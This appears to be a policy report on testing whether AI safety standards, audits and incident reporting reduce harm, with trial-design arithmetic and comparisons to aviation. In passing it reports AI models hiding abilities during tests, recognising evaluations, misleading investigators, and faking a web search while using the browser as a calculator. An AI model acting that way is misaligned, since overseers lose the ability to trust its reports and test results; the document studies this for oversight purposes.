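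| Effect of monitoring | Monitored systems in use | Unmonitored systems in use | Incidents per 100 monitored systems | Incidents per 100 unmonitored systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 90% of incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| None | 200 | 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Doubles the number of incidents | 100 | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |

To tell these situations apart, researchers need to know how common monitoring is among systems that had no incident. Medical researchers often deal with a similar problem by comparing people who have a disease with similar people who don't. AI researchers could compare systems in the same way if organisations were willing to say how they monitor the ones that had no incident.

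Mumtaz and colleagues recommend that organisations improve internal monitoring first. The advice is reasonable because people can't fix a fault they don't know about, but this common-sense reason supports it more than the 17-fold gap does.

### Does success in other industries carry over to AI?

If there are no results yet to judge AI safety standards by, perhaps regulators can use evidence from industries where similar measures seem to have worked. The strongest candidates among these measures are independent audits, independent accident investigation and systems for sharing lessons between companies.

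Brundage and colleagues argue for audits of AI developers, who keep some information confidential, so the public can't judge their safety claims from published information alone. Companies in other industries regularly let outsiders examine confidential material, for example when accountants check their finances or laboratories test their products. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

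Investigating accidents and sharing the lessons should also work for AI. An investigator can find out why an agent deleted a database without a theory of how every AI model behaves, provided the developer kept the logs. Other developers can then check their own agents for the same fault, as several did after the Hugging Face breach.

Under Stelling and colleagues' scoring, a company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would score 75% for risk governance, including who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks. The researchers suggest that companies can take governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

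One reason to doubt that results from other industries will carry over to AI is that nobody can fully specify what a general-purpose AI model should do. Engineers can test whether an aircraft's spoilers deploy when they should, but chatbot developers can't list every question a user might ask, let alone every acceptable answer. Aircraft software can have bad requirements too, though, as in the Warsaw and 737 MAX accidents.

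Another difference is that some people deliberately misuse AI, whereas brakes wear out without anyone intending it. Criminals who want help from a chatbot will keep rewording their requests until one works. A safeguard that blocked nearly every attack during an audit could fail a month later, after somebody published a way around it. Computer security standards may be a better guide to this risk than standards for preventing accidents.

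A single AI model may also run in thousands of products at once, so one fault could affect them all on the same day. Aviation faced a similar problem in 2025, when thousands of A320s needed a software change, but regulators could order airlines to act before the next flight. Nobody could easily enforce such an order for a model whose weights anyone can download. Shared faults also make usage figures less reassuring, because a million runs of one model still test only one design.

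The most serious objection is that accident records cannot cover harms that have never happened. Stelling and colleagues observe that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, which may be impossible if an AI accident is irreversible or affects the whole world. They also warn that AI systems might hide dangerous abilities during tests or get around restrictions. Inspectors of aircraft and reactors have had little reason to plan for such behavior. According to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

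Even within one industry, a method that works for one product may not work for another. Graydon and Holloway point out that DO-178C grades software by how a failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board. An aircraft with nobody on board mainly endangers people on the ground or in other aircraft, so using the same grades may direct effort to the wrong places.

The case for borrowing safety practices from other industries is strongest for ordinary failures that have a clear victim and leave evidence, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It is much weaker for failures such as a model deceiving its developer or helping someone start a pandemic. Audits and investigations might still help with these, but it is hard to predict how much from their record in other industries.

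The evidence from the industries that AI regulators borrow from is also limited. The airline audit figures can't separate the effect of audits from the possibility that safer airlines are more likely to be audited, and California's inspectors had legal powers that a private auditor lacks. A frontier developer that chooses and pays its own auditor is more like a firm applying for a workplace certificate, and there is only moderate evidence that those certificates help. Brundage and colleagues recognise the risk in this arrangement, and want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and answer to a body that can withdraw their accreditation.

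### Acting without evidence of results

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal policy", meaning policy that commits them heavily to one course. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar demand when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year. He wrote in his veto message that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

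There are good reasons for this view. Rules cost money, and a government that chooses the wrong ones may find them hard to repeal. Engineers who spend time on a useless requirement also have less time for something better.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. Companies control much of the information about how their systems fail, and have little reason to publish it. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more research with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. They also criticise Bommasani's group for not disclosing five authors' ties to AI companies in its article. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the group's argument is wrong.

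A record of past safety can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who started with no opinion about the shuttle's reliability would still have put the chance of failure on the tenth launch at 1 in 11. Even a much longer record wouldn't necessarily show that a new AI model is safe, because the model may be able to do things that earlier ones could not.

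Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use, while process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by making them register large models. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. They list 15 such measures, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States one.

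The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, though Casper and colleagues complain that it didn't say what regulators should do about these measures. Casper and Bommasani both co-wrote the proposal for frontier audits, although not every co-author endorses all of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar middle position. It counts simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, so governments don't have to wait for people to get hurt before acting. California now requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents, and both requirements are process rules in Casper and colleagues' sense.

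Casper and colleagues argue persuasively for rules that mainly produce information. If a government makes companies register models and report failures, the worst likely outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, and researchers gain the records they need to test other rules.

Their argument supports safety standards less clearly. DO-178C and ISO/IEC 42001 are also mostly about process, but conforming to them can take much more work than registering a model, and much of that work is meant to make systems safer rather than to inform the public. To justify requiring such a standard, a government needs some reason to expect it to reduce harm, but that reason doesn't have to come from accident records. If a standard costs $10 million a year, for example, requiring it is worthwhile on average as long as it has more than a 10% chance of preventing $100 million of harm a year.

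This calculation leaves out the harm a standard can do by reassuring people too much. A certificate might lead a company to release a riskier system, or a hospital to stop checking the system's answers. A government can reduce this danger by requiring a standard without treating compliance as proof of safety.

The EU's harmonised standards make that separation difficult, because the law presumes that conforming systems meet the requirements the standards cover. So it matters how committees write them, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about that process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness would let outsiders see why a committee expects each requirement to reduce harm, and challenge weak requirements before they gain legal force.

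## Ways to test an AI standard before accident data exist

Graydon and Holloway describe four strategies for finding out whether a standard works. One is to count accidents, incidents or defects, which achieves little when the records are as poor as those for AI. The other three, which don't need an accident count, are to test each requirement separately, to check conditions that must hold for the standard to work at all, and to see whether the problems it was meant to solve come back. Some researchers have begun to use these three strategies for AI, though rarely to test a particular standard.

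### Does a required test predict failures in use?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This requirement is unlikely to reduce harm unless the tests help predict how the model will behave with real users.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They examined the company's tests based on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They also tried a new method, in which they took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After each release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use.

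When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the older tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulated conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour. Other common tests are weak in a different way, because models can recognise them. An AI detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations.

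The new method also made large errors. One misbehaviour, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted. Assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall, partly because many rates hardly changed. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations also has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. These results support requiring realistic tests for common misbehaviour, but they provide little evidence about tests for rare catastrophes.

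Testing requirements one at a time doesn't show how well they work together. Suppose tests before release and monitoring after release each catch 80% of dangerous faults when studied separately. Together they miss only 4% of faults if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. Even an accurate test also prevents no harm unless the developer acts on the result.

### Do two auditors reach the same verdict?

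A standard can't work reliably if the same company passes with one auditor and fails with another. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured how much legal experts agreed on compliance with five articles of the EU AI Act, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. They had an AI model write 120 extracts from technical documents about fictional high-risk systems. Three experts from a team of six then scored each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

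The usual measure of agreement for such scores is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The experts' alpha was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random scoring gives about 0, so they disagreed about a third as much as they would have by chance. For one credit-scoring system, the three scores for risk management were 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from one strict expert and one lenient one, and alpha rose to 0.79 without them. If professional auditors differ this much, a company could improve its chances of passing by looking for a lenient one. Auditors may agree more than these experts did, because they can question staff and inspect the system, and because Marino and colleagues' team included law students.

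Agreement was also moderate in a more technical exercise. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 and differed by more than one point on only one. They tended to disagree when a document described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but nothing in the project's files showed that anyone enforced it. A standards committee could easily reduce such disagreements by specifying which file or log counts as evidence.

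Replacing people with software doesn't necessarily make assessments more consistent. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) measured agreement between three AI judges and reports alphas of 0.63 to 0.75 when they scored how a model had behaved in automated audits. When they scored how realistic the test scenarios were, alpha was between −0.04 and 0.15, so they hardly agreed. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that help companies check whether they comply with the Act. It found that the tools' results were inconsistent and irreproducible, and warned that they could give companies a false sense of compliance. One of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

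Inconsistent verdicts would also weaken any later study of accidents. Suppose conforming companies have 5 incidents per million runs and an equal-sized group of other companies has 10. If auditors put a fifth of each group in the wrong category, the rates will appear to be 6 and 9. A standard that halves incidents will seem to prevent only a third of them, and researchers will need nearly three times as many runs to detect the difference.

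*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. A useful next step would be to give ten certified ISO/IEC 42001 auditors the same company file and compare their verdicts. If they disagreed, the certificate would be unreliable. Agreement would not show that the verdicts were right, though, because auditors who check only that a risk assessment exists will nearly always agree, even if the assessment is worthless.

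### Experiments with assessors and audit levels

To find out whether assessors are right, researchers need cases with a known answer. In *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, Holloway and Johnson (2014) wanted to test regulators this way. They were concerned with standards that require the developer to argue that a system is safe, as UL 4600 does for automated vehicles. Critics say that regulators need much more skill to judge such arguments than to check whether a developer followed prescribed steps.

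Holloway and Johnson proposed a survey of aviation regulators' education, training and daily work, followed by small experiments. In one, regulators would compare the strength of different arguments for the same conclusion. In another, they would judge an argument for safety that didn't rely on conformance to existing standards. The experiments would test the hypotheses that regulators lack the knowledge for either task. Holloway and Johnson doubted that any regulator would take part in the survey, and thought it even less likely that enough individuals would join the experiments. They also noted that it would be hard to invent a system realistic enough for a fair test but simple enough to have a right answer.

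Marino and colleagues' method offers a partial solution. They used software to instruct the AI model whether and how each fictional system should break the law, so researchers could check whether assessors spot the intended breach. Marino and colleagues instead compared ten AI models' scores with the median expert score. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of it for 113 of the 120 documents. Another, o3 mini, scored 54% of documents more leniently than the experts did and only 2% more strictly. Newer models may do better, but if many companies used the same lenient AI auditor, they would all benefit from the same mistakes.

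Planting flaws in a working system is a more direct test. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor that could only query medical prediction models found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures involved the model with the smallest planted reversal, a flaw that gives a risk factor the opposite of its real effect. A fair test of auditors should therefore include subtle flaws as well as obvious ones.

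Planted flaws could also show whether a stricter audit finds more of them. Daniels wanted to compare levels of DO-178B by having one team verify software at Level D and another verify the same software at Level C, but any difference in their results might come from the teams' skill. Assigning several teams at random to each level would reduce this problem but cost more.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of AI audit, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Researchers could compare the lowest two by planting the same flaws, such as a safety filter that ignores one language, in several copies of a system and assigning teams to audit them at level 1 or level 2. If the level 2 teams found no more flaws than the level 1 teams, the deeper access and extra expense of level 2 would be hard to justify.

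McDermid suggested a cheaper first test of a standard's levels, in which experts review them on paper. If the standard passed, researchers could move on to an experiment, perhaps with students, and then to company data. He suspected that EN 50128, the European railway software standard, would fail because of how its requirements are worded.

### Does an old problem come back?

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation that fails to meet a requirement must consider how to remove the cause so that the failure doesn't happen again, and must review whether its action worked. This rule is fairly easy to test because researchers know which failure to look for and can count how often it happens before and after the organisation tries to fix it.

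For example, GPT-5.1 began misusing the browser as a calculator, and GPT-5.4 still did so in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations. At that rate, researchers would need about 270,000 conversations, half from before a fix and half from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the fix had halved the rate. Williams and colleagues analysed 1.3 million conversations, so a large developer could easily run this test.

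A simple before-and-after comparison could still mislead. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, so a fall after a fix might be ordinary variation. To check whether the fix worked, researchers could compare several weeks before and after it, or give it to a random half of users.

The method also misses new problems, including any that the fix creates. A model trained not to use its browser as a calculator might start guessing the answers, and the count for the old problem would still fall to zero.

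### A planned experiment

None of these tests can show that a whole standard reduces incidents. For that, researchers could run a randomised trial among companies that deploy AI agents, because these companies far outnumber frontier developers. Every company would agree to adopt the standard, and a lottery would decide which adopted it immediately and which a year later. During that year, the late adopters would serve as the comparison group. Researchers would compare incidents per monitored run, defining "incident" in advance, for example as an agent changing something it had no permission to change.

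As a hypothetical example, suppose agents have one incident per 10,000 runs and the standard halves that rate. With the same error rates as for airliners, the trial would need about 70 incidents, or about 940,000 runs split equally between the two groups.

This assumes that every run is independent, but runs at the same company share the same staff, tools and safeguards. The AI audit of medical models shows how much this can matter. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so 72 runs provided only as much information as 24. The general correction is the *design effect*:

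design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of runs from each company and ρ is the correlation between outcomes at the same company. For the medical audit, m was 3 and ρ was 1, which gives 3. Suppose each company in the trial contributes 100,000 runs and ρ is 0.0001. The design effect is then about 11, and the trial needs about 10 million runs.

Incidents are so rare that even a correlation of 0.0001 allows large differences between companies. At that correlation, the standard deviation of their incident rates is as large as the average rate. The table shows how this affects the size of the trial.

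| Runs per company | Design effect | Total runs needed | Companies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 million | about 1,030 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.9 million | 188 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 10 million | 103 |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 95 million | 95 |

Beyond about 100,000 runs per company, extra runs hardly reduce the number of companies the trial needs. Even with unlimited runs it would need about 94, so a few large developers can't provide a convincing test, however much people use their products.

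Records from before the trial would allow a smaller trial, because researchers could compare each company with its own past. About 33 companies and 3.3 million runs would be enough if each company contributed 50,000 runs from before the lottery and 50,000 from after it, and if all the companies' incident rates would have changed by the same proportion without the standard. Much of this reduction in size would be lost if companies kept switching to new models that changed their incident rates unpredictably.

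The audits might not cost much. Marino and colleagues cite an estimate of €7,500 to assess one system under the AI Act. At that price, assessing one system at each of 103 companies would cost about €770,000. Deeper audits and the companies' own work to meet the standard could cost far more.

### What could still go wrong

The lottery makes the two groups of companies similar at the start, but their monitoring can differ later. If the standard improves monitoring, the early adopters might detect 90% of their incidents and the late adopters only 60%. If the late adopters actually had 500 incidents and the early adopters 250, the records would show 300 and 225. The standard would then appear to reduce incidents by 25%, when the true reduction was 50%.

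The best remedy is to have one independent team monitor both groups with the same tools, without knowing which companies adopted the standard. The team could also add fake incidents to the logs. If it found 60 of the 100 fakes in one group and 90 of the 100 in the other, dividing the recorded counts of real incidents by 0.6 and 0.9 would give the true figures. This works only if the fakes are as hard to spot as real incidents.

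Independent monitoring also matters because companies have reasons not to report incidents, such as the risk of losing customers or being sued. Companies that had just paid to adopt a standard might be especially reluctant to report that it wasn't working. Matias and Zhang add that training can reward AI models for misleading testers and investigators, so an agent's own account of what it did isn't reliable evidence either.

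Some companies assigned to adopt the standard early won't manage it. Researchers should still count them as early adopters, because removing them would leave the better-organised companies and bring back the selection effect. But if 30% of the companies assigned to adopt early never did, a standard that halved incidents would appear to reduce incidents by only 35%, and the trial would need more than twice as many runs to detect the effect.

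Many of the companies would also use agents built on the same few models, so an update to one model could change the incident rate at dozens of companies on the same day. Researchers could reduce this problem by holding a separate lottery among the companies using each model, so that an update affected both groups about equally.

Finally, the trial would mostly count minor incidents. As with precursors at nuclear plants, a fall in minor incidents would be only indirect evidence about the risk of disasters.

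### What incident reports should add

Outside a trial, researchers depend on the records that companies and governments choose to keep. Two proposals would improve these records. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out 29 criteria for incident reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations in response to the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The table compares both proposals with what researchers need to test a standard.

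| What researchers need | OECD criteria | GovAI recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Only a rough, optional category, from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment" | Not included |
| Near misses | Included if they qualify as "hazards" | Compulsory reports |
| Conformance status | Not included | Not included |
| Fixed definitions | Set categories for severity and type of harm | Would extend reporting to training, testing and internal use |
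| Preserved logs | Supporting material required, but no rule on keeping logs | A list of data developers must keep |
| Protection for candid reports | Not included | A trial of legal protection |

The most serious gaps in both proposals are conformance status and exact exposure. Only seven of the OECD's criteria are compulsory, and these don't include the date, the developer or the name of the AI system. A report could therefore meet all seven and still be useless for testing a standard. The OECD wanted a form that anyone could fill in, including members of the public who may not know these details, so the developer would have to supply them separately.

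Monthly reports from companies would work better than more questions on the incident form. Each company could report how many times its agents ran, which model versions they used, and which edition of a standard covered them. Companies with no incidents would have to report too, because otherwise researchers can't tell what share of the systems that didn't fail met the standard.

Definitions also need to be more precise. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft form has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define the term. One company might give the day it fixed the system, and another the day the harm stopped. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible. Without them, a company might record its own agent's break-in as an attack by an unknown hacker.

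### Confidential reporting

Aviation has a way to encourage people to report near misses. In 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

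NASA has run such a system for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which can't punish them, and NASA removes their names before publishing anything. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares regulators with other agencies as recipients of reports, using case studies from nine industries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours reporting to an independent outside body.

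A near-miss reporting system for AI could let an engineer report that an agent had nearly deleted a customer's records, even if the employer would rather not disclose it. Other companies could then check for the same fault. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses involving AI.

Confidential reports would be much less useful for testing a standard. Their number would depend partly on how willing people were to report, and removing the company's name would remove the link to its conformance record. The trusted broker that Graydon and Holloway suggested could address the second problem by adding the company's conformance status and exposure to each report before removing the name. But with only about a dozen frontier developers, readers might easily guess which one a report describes. Confidentiality would work better for the many companies that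 deploy agents.

### Cost, secrecy and liability

Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring more reports could burden both companies and the authorities that read them. A company whose agents have one minor incident per 10,000 runs would have to file 1,000 reports for every 10 million runs. It could instead send full reports only for serious incidents and a random sample of the others, along with the total number of incidents of each type. Matias and Zhang recommend building systems that make reporting cheaper. Counting runs should cost little, since companies that pay for AI by usage already keep similar records.

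Secrecy is harder to deal with. Competitors could use run counts to estimate how fast a company is growing, so the broker might publish only rates, or totals for groups of companies. Logs can contain customers' private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes identify the writers even after the company removes their names. Researchers could study the logs on the company's own computers and take away only the counts.

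Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a private agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear exactly how they use the agreement, and it doesn't cover the ordinary incidents that a trial would count.

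Liability gives companies the strongest reason to stay silent, because a candid report could be used against them in court. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act already gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting. GovAI wants governments to test legal protection for early, candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in reporting, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting and using approved auditors to help detect it.

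Too much protection could let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting the harm first. A law could avoid this by barring courts from using the report while still letting victims sue and prove the harm with other evidence. Companies would still have some reason to fear reporting, because a report might alert victims who didn't know that an AI agent had harmed them.
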